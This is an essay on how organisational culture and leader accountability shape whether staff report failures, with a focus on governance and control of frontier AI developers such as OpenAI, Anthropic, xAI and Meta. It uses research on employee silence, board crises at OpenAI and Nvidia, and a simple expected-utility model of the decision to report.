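# How organisational culture affects whether staff report failures to leaders who cannot be held accountable

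## Reporting a failure and holding a leader to account

A failure report is any communication in which staff tell someone, inside or outside their organisation, that something has gone wrong or is about to. It can be a formal complaint to a regulator or a remark at the end of a meeting. Staff are well placed to make such reports because they are closest to the work. The European Commission's glossary entry *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* notes that people who report breaches of EU law are often the first to know of a threat to the public. Leaders tend to hear later, after the news has passed through several managers, and sometimes they first hear it from a journalist.

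In most organisations, a board, the owners, a minister or a court can ask a leader why nobody acted on a reported failure. Some leaders answer to nobody like this, at least in practice. What happens to a failure report then depends heavily on whether the leader wants to hear it, and on what staff expect to happen to people who bring bad news. Sociologists, economists, lawyers and accident investigators have each studied parts of this problem, mostly outside the technology industry. It has become pressing at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, because their staff hold most of the evidence about how safe those models are.

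### Telling a manager, going around the managers, going public

An employee with bad news ordinarily tells a manager. The employee can also bypass managers and tell a board member, an ethics office, an inspector or a regulator. This is whistleblowing when the report concerns wrongdoing or danger and the recipient can act on it. Employees can also go public, through a journalist or in their own name, and hope that readers will put pressure on whoever can act.

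*Scope, Definitions and Conditions for Protection*, the opening chapter of the European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers, draws a similar distinction between internal reporting (within a company or public body), external reporting (to the competent authorities) and public disclosure. The match is not exact, because EU law counts a message to a company's ethics hotline as internal reporting even though it bypasses the sender's managers. If the people who run the hotline work for the chief executive, the message returns to the chain of command at a higher level. This makes little difference for most purposes, but it matters when the message is about the chief executive.

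The directive covers reasonable suspicions, and breaches that are very likely to occur as well as those that have occurred. However, it covers only breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, transport safety and nuclear safety. Many failures break no law, such as misreading an instrument or skipping a check that only the company's own manual requires, but they are still worth reporting.

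People who report wrongdoing rarely go to the press first. According to *Internal Reporting*, a guide from Ethical Systems, a group that applies research to business ethics, the great majority tell someone inside the organisation and do not want to cause bad publicity. Where organisations punish or discourage these internal reports, bad practices typically get worse until somebody's conscience drives them to the press or a government agency. Public disclosures therefore often follow several internal reports that led to no action.

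### Silence, culture and psychological safety

Silence means knowingly withholding a concern that someone in authority could use, as when an engineer notices a fault but does not mention it in a meeting. Morrison and Milliken, in *Sounds of Silence*, call it organisational silence when most of a workforce behaves this way. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. They also interviewed working MBA students, 85 percent of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. Neither figure measures how many failures went unreported, and MBA students are a convenient sample more than a representative one, but feeling unable to speak up is evidently common.

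According to Morrison and Milliken, people keep quiet because they believe that speaking up is dangerous or that it would change nothing (futility). The danger is retaliation, meaning any harm done to a person because they reported. The European Union defines retaliation broadly enough to include omissions, such as withholding a promotion. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether an omission is retaliation. Morrison and Milliken describe how someone voices dissent, misses an expected promotion soon afterwards for whatever reason, and becomes a warning that colleagues pass around. Staff can therefore come to fear retaliation even where it is rare.

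Leaders can mistake silence for agreement. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, saw this in NASA's review before the launch. According to The Space Review, dozens of people packed the room and others listened by speakerphone. Managers asked whether anyone dissented, heard nothing and concluded that all was well. Gehman said people were too intimidated to speak.

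Those people's beliefs about what would happen if they spoke are part of organisational culture, meaning the shared expectations about how people behave, including what happens to those who bring bad news. The report of Gehman's inquiry, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), defines culture more widely as the "values, norms, beliefs, and practices that govern how an institution functions", and warns that it can survive reorganisations and the reassignment of key people. Culture can also differ a good deal from what leaders announce. NASA officials told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice.

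Psychological safety is a narrower idea and belongs to a group. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines it as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, meaning that members trust the others not to embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. Edmondson distinguishes it from cohesion, because it can be very hard to disagree in a close-knit group, and from being permissive or constantly cheerful. She illustrates it with an earlier study of drug errors, in which two teams at the same hospital differed in a way that a hospital-wide average would have hidden. A nurse in one team said that the drugs were so toxic that you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about a mistake, while a nurse in the other said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

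Staff may feel safe reporting a failure and still doubt that it will do any good. Edmondson treats the belief that a team can do something useful with the information as a separate condition. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, this belief mattered less than she had predicted. Teams with more psychological safety discussed errors more openly and asked for help more, and confidence in the team predicted nothing further once she controlled for safety. But those teams were talking largely about their own work, so it would be rash to conclude that futility matters little when staff have to report a failure to a chief executive who may not want to hear about it.

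### What accountability consists of

People use "accountable" loosely, often as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the word had become a dustbin for good intentions and proposed a strict meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens breaks this into seven elements, but to judge whether a leader is accountable, it is enough to ask whether someone is informed, can demand an explanation and can impose a consequence.

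Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some would count a relationship as accountability if the actor merely has to report and defend his or her actions. Bovens sides with those who also require the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever uses it. That possibility distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. For Bovens, the sanction can be a fine, a veto, a call for resignation or a ruined reputation, and the body that asks the questions need not be the one that acts on the answers. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot penalise anybody, so they expose a fault and leave a parliament to press the minister.

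Much openness does not count as accountability under this definition. A chief executive who gives frequent interviews and publishes long essays about safety has informed the public, but has chosen what to explain, and no particular body is entitled to reject the explanation. As Bovens argues more generally, transparency gives a forum information but does not create the forum.

A leader is unaccountable when one of the parts is missing in practice, even if the formal rules provide for it. A board may have full legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it is not informed if everything it knows about the company comes from the chief executive. If it is informed but lets vague answers to its questions pass, it cannot in practice demand an explanation. And if dismissing the chief executive would send half the staff to a competitor, the directors may decide that they can never use their power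 to do so. Bovens was writing about public authorities in the EU. Applying his test to companies, where accountability depends largely on votes and board seats, means asking whether the people who hold a power could really exercise it.

Whether a leader is accountable also depends on the conduct in question. Leaders answer to a particular person or body for particular conduct, so one who answers to investors every quarter for revenue may not have to answer to anyone for a safety test.

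Holding a leader to account depends partly on failure reports, because they are one of the main ways a board or regulator learns what has gone wrong. A board cannot question a leader about failures it has not heard of, so widespread silence among staff can make a leader unaccountable even where every formal power is in place.

### Leaders whom nobody can punish, and leaders who cannot afford to know

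Whether a leader wants to hear about a failure depends on what might happen once the leader knows. The news might create legal liability, delay a launch or discredit a decision that the leader has already defended. This is separate from whether anyone can punish or remove the leader, so accountability alone does not show whether a leader will want to hear about failures.

Admiral Hyman Rickover comes close to being a leader who heard about failures but could not be held to account. He built the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme and ran it for some three decades, until the Reagan administration retired him in 1982. He had enough support in Congress to outlast most of the superiors who might have wanted him gone. Notes on accident prevention from the US Department of Energy record that he "insisted on hearing bad news" and kept his door open for it. Admirers may well have made that account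 more flattering, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same habit in the programme two decades after he left. The programme's directors served for at least eight years, and its leaders encouraged minority opinions. When nobody offered one, they considered it management's job to do the critical examination.

Managers at the Karolinska Institute and its hospital in Stockholm provide the reverse case. Essén and Alvesson (2026) studied them in *Juggling Ambiguity in Sustained Ignoring Work*, using interviews, court recordings and nearly 6,000 pages of documents. In 2010 Karolinska hired Paolo Macchiarini, a celebrated surgeon who replaced patients' windpipes with plastic tubes. Four of his five referees had praised his technique but doubted his moral compass and thought he took excessive risks. Colleagues then saw that his patients never seemed to recover. They told their line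 managers, cautiously at first and more formally later, and the warnings reached managers at five levels. Karolinska kept supporting him publicly until the press took up the story, and fired him in 2016.

These managers could be held accountable. Swedish rules gave them a formal duty to respond, outside investigators later reviewed their decisions, and some of those whom Essén and Alvesson approached were afraid of becoming scapegoats. But they had strong reasons not to accept the warnings. Karolinska needed a breakthrough, and one manager remembered thinking of Macchiarini as "someone who could save us". Essén and Alvesson conclude that managers were largely protecting that hope and their own and the institution's reputations. They did so by treating the question of whether the warnings were true as impossibly complex and the surgeon's genius as obvious. The evidence on motive is limited,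 since much of it comes from people looking back years later or testifying in court. The managers described a frustrating struggle to cope, and the study found no coordinated plan.

Sociologists call the deliberate version of this "strategic ignorance". *How to study strategic ignorance in organizations* quotes a definition by Linsey McGoey that includes using the unknowns in a situation to "deny liability in the aftermath of disaster". New Humanist, introducing an interview with McGoey, gives the example of Rupert Murdoch, who said he had known nothing of the crimes when the phone-hacking scandal broke at his British newspapers in 2011. Whether or not that was true, leaders have an incentive to avoid being told about failures, because this defence is available only if nobody can show that they were told.

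The two conditions therefore need separate treatment. If the penalty depends on what a leader knew, making the leader easier to punish can also give them more reason to avoid finding out. A leader who can't be punished has one fewer reason to avoid bad news, but can also ignore it without penalty. Some leaders will be both beyond punishment and unwilling to hear bad news, and that unwillingness can come and go. The same chief executive may welcome news of a fault in March and dread it just before a launch.

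### An engineer with two days to go

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a frontier AI developer finds, two days before a new model's release, that a colleague ran one of the safety tests wrongly. In the test, the model answers several hundred questions about dangerous pathogens, and a script grades how useful the answers would be to someone trying to make one. The script graded only the first few lines of each answer, so it scored long, detailed answers as useless and the model passed. The engineer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, but she knows that the company no longer has grounds for saying it is safe in this respect. A proper rerun would take four days. Her manager has already signed off the results, and the chief executive has announced the release date.

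Suppose that nobody can remove this chief executive, who owns most of the votes but has staked nothing personal on the test. If the employee's report reaches the chief executive, it causes only a short delay. Now suppose that the board could dismiss the chief executive tomorrow, and that the chief executive has already assured it in writing that the model passed. That assurance was an honest mistake, but anyone who reads the report and leaves it uncorrected is knowingly letting a false statement stand. The facts about the script are the same in both cases, but the accountable chief executive has more reason to wish that the employee had not written.

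People outside the organisation may well never find the error. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) treats manufacturers and distributors as the primary source of evidence on product safety, which it gives as the reason reports from their staff are so valuable. Frontier AI is an extreme case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, calls the most influential developers "extremely opaque on critical topics". It cites a 2024 index on which major developers scored on average 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models once in use. It also notes that most of what the public learns about a developer's practices is what the developer deliberately discloses. The exception is what employees reveal, and in 2024 several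 current and former employees signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn".

Outside testers find faults that staff miss, and Bommasani and colleagues want many more such testers, partly because developers alone do not fully understand their own models. But a tester learns nothing about a grading script on the company's servers by questioning the finished model. The engineer also might not have a breach of law to report. Bommasani and colleagues observed in June 2025 that releasing a model in violation of the company's own safety policy might be plainly risky and still break no existing law, though California has legislated since. If she says nothing, the company releases the model on schedule and publishes a statement that the model passed its safety tests.

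## Finding out who can overrule or remove the leader

The engineer who found the faulty grading script benefits from going past her chief executive only if someone else can delay the release. Organisation charts rarely show who that is. She or anyone judging the company from outside can find out by listing everyone who could stop one of the leader's decisions or dismiss the leader. The list should cover the board, the shareholders, any trust or non-profit that controls the company, lenders, regulators, courts, and staff who could leave together. For each, she needs to know who appoints them, where they get their information, and whether they have ever used their power.

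Directors are unlikely to overrule a chief executive who chose them and can replace them. Past use of a power is the most convincing evidence that it is real, but such evidence is scarce and hard to interpret. A board that has never dismissed a chief executive may be timid, or its chief executives may have performed well.

The power to stop a decision and the power to dismiss a leader should be listed separately. A body that can hold back a single product can act without causing a crisis, whereas directors who can only dismiss the leader may tolerate a lot before they do. An engineer who reports a fault two days before a product's release needs someone who can order a delay.

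Lenders, regulators and courts usually have narrower powers than people assume. A lender can demand its money back if the borrower breaks the terms of the loan, but those terms seldom mention safety tests. Regulators can act only within their legal remit, and courts can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This duty is a limited check on the leader because, under Delaware law, only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue to enforce it, and employees and members of the public can't.

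### Control of five AI developers in late 2026

Readers can answer many of these questions from company filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus for its public share sale that November. SpaceX's *S-1/A* is the equivalent filing for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has merged with SpaceX. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

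| Developer | Who controls the shareholder vote | Who chooses the board | Special bodies | Share listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Shareholders do not choose directors; Microsoft held 27% after the 2025 restructuring | The Foundation appoints every director | The Foundation, with a safety and security committee | Confidential filing in June 2026; no listing in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% through one special share | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' share decides the rest | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nasdaq, November 2026 |
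| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes at its owner, Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin | None with power over Alphabet's management | Alphabet has traded since 2004 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% | Zuckerberg, through his votes | None with power over the chief executive | Since 2012 |
| xAI | Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its listing | Musk, through his votes | None with power over the chief executive | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

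Meta and SpaceX are the clearest cases. Zuckerberg owns only about 13 percent of Meta's shares, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026), but his shares carry extra votes. Musk also holds shares with extra votes, which give him 85.1 percent of the votes at SpaceX, a figure that Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) took from the company's filing. He has also added a protection against removal. Fortune (2026) explained that only the holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and because he controls those votes, he cannot be removed without his own agreement.

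Lucian Bebchuk, who studies corporate governance at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that this clause is uncommon. Boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. The clause denies SpaceX's directors a small power that directors have at an ordinary controlled company. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive and force him to replace them publicly, which at least shows everyone that something is wrong.

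Courts are a weaker check at SpaceX too. Its filing pushes some shareholder disputes into arbitration, as Wang reported, and arbitration is normally private. Courts can still act as a check at Meta. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes a new challenge in Delaware to a change in Meta's share structure that would preserve Zuckerberg's control.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold the controlling vote, but neither is chief executive. An employee with news that Hassabis did not want to hear would therefore have several people to take it to, though they might not listen. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single corporation should control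 very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021. If DeepMind had succeeded, its leaders would have had more freedom from a commercial owner, but also fewer people above them.

Anthropic divides control between two small groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders' single share outvotes everyone else on most other matters. A majority of the co-founders decides how to cast it, so any four can control the result, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

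The trustees cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They can elect and remove directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out, and those directors can dismiss him. Directors from the trust's side hold a bare majority, four of seven seats. If the other three supported Amodei, one hesitant director from the trust's side could keep him in office, and the trustees would have to replace that director and try again. They could do so, but they would need determination and very good information.

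The trustees probably do not have such information. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who have since picked their successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank, so at least two of them also run another organisation. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if they have the support of employees, who hold a separate class of shares with limited votes.

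The trust is known to have used its power only to make appointments. Anthropic announced that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, to the board in April 2026. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, so they would be natural people to receive a failure report that the chief executive did not want. However, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominations and governance committee. She also chairs the board. Nasdaq's rules would normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but they exempt companies with a controlling holder.

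Anthropic's stock market listing did not make its leaders easier to remove. The Legal 500 compared drafts of the prospectus and found that the first left control with the trust and contained no founders' share, while a later one gave the founders a majority. Public shareholders now own a large part of the company but cannot change the result of a vote. They do get regular financial reports and can sue over misleading statements, so executives who make such statements face some legal risk.

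On paper, OpenAI offers the engineer the most recourse. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the Foundation obtained a veto over new model releases when it agreed its new structure with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025. Its safety committee could therefore delay a model without dismissing anybody. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has since joined that committee and the Foundation's board. The Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, is a Foundation director, and most of the other directors also sat on the company's board when the structure took effect. If they blocked a release, they would be overruling a company they help to run.

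### Two chief executives who came back

OpenAI's board used its strongest power on Friday 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, and the result is the best available test of formal control against real control. The non-profit's six directors had complete legal authority over the company, and no shareholder could outvote them. Four of them dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. In their announcement they alleged, without giving an example, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and had hindered its ability to do its job.

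Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no say in Altman's dismissal. It offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever also signed it, three days after the dismissal. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed.

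The staff had no formal vote, but they reversed a decision that the directors had the right to make. They could do this because the company's value lay largely in what they knew, and a rich competitor was ready to hire all of them at once. A list of people who can overrule a leader should therefore also include anyone who can overrule those people.

The directors' case has since become clearer. Toner said in a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had come to the board in October 2023 with complaints about Altman and supporting documents. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes one such complaint. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,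 that the legal department considered a safety board's review of a new model unnecessary. When she checked, the company's top lawyer was puzzled about where Altman had got that impression.

Sutskever's testimony shows how carefully these people proceeded. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit purpose, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request, using screenshots that came mostly from Murati. He sent it in a self-deleting form and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until the majority of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

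Two of the most senior people at the company had evidence that the board could use, and at least one of them waited to share it until the board's membership changed. Less senior staff are unlikely to have found it easier to come forward. But Sutskever's testimony also weakens the directors' case. He conceded that he had taken some of the allegations from Murati without checking them with the people involved, and he called the board inexperienced and its process rushed.

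There are serious arguments for Altman's return. The employees knew the company far better than three part-time directors did, and nearly all of them wanted him back. They had asked the directors for the evidence and had not received it. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the non-profit would have kept its legal powers over a company without staff, and the technology would have ended up in an ordinary business with no public purpose.

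The new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

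That finding deserves some weight, but the new board commissioned the review and never published the full report, so outsiders cannot see what witnesses said or how WilmerHale assessed it. The staff letter is also weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than the number of signatures suggests. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and they would have lost the proceeds if the company collapsed. They could also see who had signed. Some presumably thought Altman was an excellent chief executive, but others may have thought only that the directors were about to wreck the company.

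The old board had the power to dismiss Altman, but it failed largely because of how it gathered and shared information. Its members depended on him for news about the company, collected their evidence in secret from a few frightened executives, and then could not or would not show it to anyone whose support they needed. If many staff had regularly reported failures to the board, it would have either had a stronger case or found out that it had no case.

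Jensen Huang, co-founder of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports about his personal relationships. Five days later the board's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the directors had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate him, according to Beebom's *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn* (2026). On 23 November the directors voted unanimously to bring him back.

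Huang owned only a few percent of Nvidia and had no special votes, so voting control cannot explain the reversal. The directors said they were satisfied about his candour after discussions with him, and that senior US officials had given them no reason to fear for national security. They were also under pressure. Noroeste's *Nvidia restituye a Huang como presidente y CEO tras voto unánime* (2026) describes an open letter calling for his return with more than 100,000 digital signatures, and President Trump had publicly said he would not mind Huang returning. The shares rose more than 30 percent before trading opened on the day of the announcement, wiping out the losses since his departure, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

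The Nvidia case differs from OpenAI's in some respects. Huang resigned, and nobody has shown that Nvidia's staff forced the board's decision. The directors also kept some independence from him: Jones remained chair, an investigation by independent directors continued, and a new chief compliance officer will report to a board committee. Still, the directors at both companies had all the formal powers they needed and found within days that they did not want to continue without the chief executive they had lost. Employees at either company now know this when they decide whether to report the chief executive to the board.

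### Colleagues who owe the leader their jobs

Most leaders never face a vote on their dismissal. The executives around them are the people most likely to restrain them day to day, and economists have tried to measure whether it matters who appointed those executives.

Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, measured what share of the other top executives and directors at each of a set of listed American companies were appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. Where the share was higher, the company was more likely to commit fraud and less likely to get caught, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job if the fraud came out. Links through a shared university, former employer or club had no significant effect, which suggests that owing someone a job matters more than knowing them socially.

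In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, Landier, Sauvagnat, Sraer and Thesmar (2013) counted a top executive as independent if he or she had joined the company before the current chief executive took over. Companies with fewer independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. This held after the economists controlled for board independence and other standard measures of governance. They suggest that executives who do not owe their careers to the chief executive are more willing to resist his or her bad ideas, even though they are formally subordinates.

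Executives cannot be randomly assigned to companies, so both studies' findings may have other explanations. A company in trouble often hires a new chief executive who clears out the old team, which would produce low profits and few independent executives without one causing the other. A dishonest chief executive may choose pliable colleagues, in which case the appointments partly result from the dishonesty. Researchers also see only the frauds that were discovered, so Khanna, Kim and Lu had to use a statistical model to separate committing fraud from being caught. The studies make it plausible that appointees pass on less bad news, but they measured outcomes such as fraud and poor acquisitions, not what anyone reported.

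The measure is easy to apply at a company that existed before its current leader joined. An assessor can list the directors and the people who report directly to the leader, then count how many joined before the leader did. At a company whose founder still runs it, that count is zero or includes only the other founders. It is more useful there to count the people who were appointed by someone other than the leader and whom the leader cannot dismiss. Anthropic's four trust-elected directors meet both conditions. The executives who run its safety teams work for management, as their counterparts do at the other four developers.

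### The case for founder control

Restrictions on shareholders can sometimes help safety, because shareholders may press for an early release. If the engineer's chief executive is a founder with a majority of the votes, they can take four days to rerun the test and ignore the complaints. A chief executive whom investors can dismiss may have to explain the missed date to people who care mainly about revenue.

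Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its leaders may take decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Altman has used similar reasoning to keep OpenAI private, saying that listing during a major change in what models can do might push the company to put investors' expectations above safety (Mint, *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private*, 2026).

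Founder control does not seem to deter investors. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with several classes beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This difference may exist because more promising founders were able to demand better terms, and share prices are a poor measure of safety. But the figures are evidence against the idea that founders with secure control generally run their companies badly.

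The argument's weakness is that a founder can use the same votes to ignore people who are worried about safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety on its platforms. The Straits Times notes that Meta had for years resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise such concerns at annual meetings. Those shareholders wanted more caution, but they could never win a vote that Zuckerberg opposed because he controlled a majority of the votes.

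Control over votes does not remove commercial pressure either. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which is enough to pay what is due within twelve months, but it needs a great deal of revenue to pay the rest. Competitors add to the pressure. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow its development only if the rest of the industry did too, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

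Founder control helps safety when the founders want to hear about failures and are able to act on them. Anthropic's founders have put some limits on themselves, since no single founder controls the special share and the trust's directors could outvote them on the board. Musk and Zuckerberg have accepted no comparable limits. If the chief executive of SpaceX or Meta rejects an employee's report, the employee can still go to a regulator, a court or a journalist, but nobody inside the company can overrule the chief executive.

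## Working out what staff risk and gain by reporting

Employees who know that nobody inside the company can overrule the chief executive still have to decide whether to report what they have found. A simple rule describes the choice. A person reports a failure if

p × V > q × L + c

On the left, p is the chance that the report changes the outcome, and V is the value the person places on that change. On the right, q is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss it would cause, and c is the effort and social strain of reporting, which the person bears whatever happens. The rule counts only the difference this one report makes, so if a colleague is certain to raise the same fault, p is close to zero however serious the fault is.

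Take the engineer who found, two days before a release, that a faulty script had let the model pass a safety test. Suppose she assigns a value of 100 to a delay long enough to rerun the test, a loss of 150 to retaliation, and a loss of 5 to the effort and awkwardness of reporting. The scale is her own, so only the ratios between these numbers matter.

She might put p at 0.4 and q at 0.1 if the chief executive answers to a board that would want to know why nobody reran the test. Her expected gain from reporting is then 40 and her expected loss is 20, so she reports. An unaccountable chief executive who does not want the news can ignore it, and can punish her without explaining why to anybody. If p falls to 0.04 and q rises to 0.3, her expected gain is 4 and her expected loss is 50, so she says nothing.

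| Situation | p | q | Expected gain (p × V) | Expected cost (q × L + c) | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable leader | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 | 20 | Yes |
| Unaccountable leader | 0.04 | 0.3 | 4 | 50 | No |
| Unaccountable leader, all retaliation removed | 0.04 | 0 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Unaccountable leader, only her influence restored | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 | 50 | No |
| Unaccountable leader, both repairs made | 0.4 | 0 | 40 | 5 | Yes |

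The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or q for an engineer in her position. In this example, she has enough reason to report only if the company ends all retaliation and she regains her influence. If only the retaliation ends, even a small effort isn't worthwhile, because her report would almost certainly change nothing. If she only regains her influence, the threat of retaliation still outweighs what she could achieve by reporting.

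Neither repair has to be complete for her to report. With p at 0.25 and q at 0.1, her expected gain of 25 exceeds her expected loss of 20, so she reports. In the case where she compared 4 with 5, p would only have to rise from 0.04 to 0.06 for her to report. If q stays at 0.3, however, she would report only if p exceeded 0.5.

The example assumes that a leader who cannot be held accountable is also unwilling to listen, but some do listen. Admiral Rickover answered to almost nobody and insisted on hearing bad news, so an engineer who worked for him might have put p higher than an engineer whose chief executive was nervous but had a strong board. Middle managers also matter, because they can soften a report before it reaches the leader.

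### What staff believe will happen

An employee acts on what she believes p and q to be. If she thinks the chance of retaliation is 0.3, she stays quiet even if it is really 0.05.

The interviews mentioned earlier with 40 working MBA students, 34 of whom had at some time felt unable to raise a concern, also covered their reasons. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) found that 25 percent mentioned futility and 22.5 percent mentioned retaliation or punishment. That is a difference of one person, so the interviews cannot show which matters more. Social worries were more common, with 30 percent fearing a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" and 27.5 percent fearing damage to relationships they relied on. People could give several reasons, so the percentages overlap.

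This suggests that the engineer's c of 5 may be too low. Milliken and colleagues propose, as a theory they had not tested, that a bad label spreads, so colleagues stop trusting the person and sharing information with them, and the person's work suffers, which then seems to confirm the label. If they are right, this could ruin a career even if no manager retaliates.

Several interviewees had kept quiet about concerns similar to the engineer's. Just over a third felt unable to raise problems with how their organisation worked, and a man at a non-profit said that staff generally did not tell project directors about gaps in the research process. Of the 34 who had kept quiet about something, 26 said that colleagues also knew about the issue and felt uncomfortable raising it.

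Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to an expected-utility calculation much like the rule above, but they think such a calculation leaves out emotion. Frightened people more easily remember stories that fit their fear, so they may overestimate the danger.

Other people may never weigh what they risk and gain by reporting. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) describes four studies of beliefs about speaking up that people take for granted, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. These beliefs were widespread, and they helped to predict who stayed silent even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. One is that speaking up harms a career. According to Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, Detert and Edmondson found that people sometimes experience their reluctance less as fear than as "a sense of inappropriateness". Such beliefs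 are hard to correct because people who never report anything don't find out what would have happened if they had.

Power also affects these beliefs. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and surveyed both health-care workers and employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), people who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to withhold concerns, but much less so if they thought their supervisor was open to hearing them. In *Can we talk?* (2021), Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues surveyed staff at a large health-care organisation over three weeks and found that those who felt empowered by a good relationship with their manager hid less bad news, particularly where there was less preoccupation with the bottom line.

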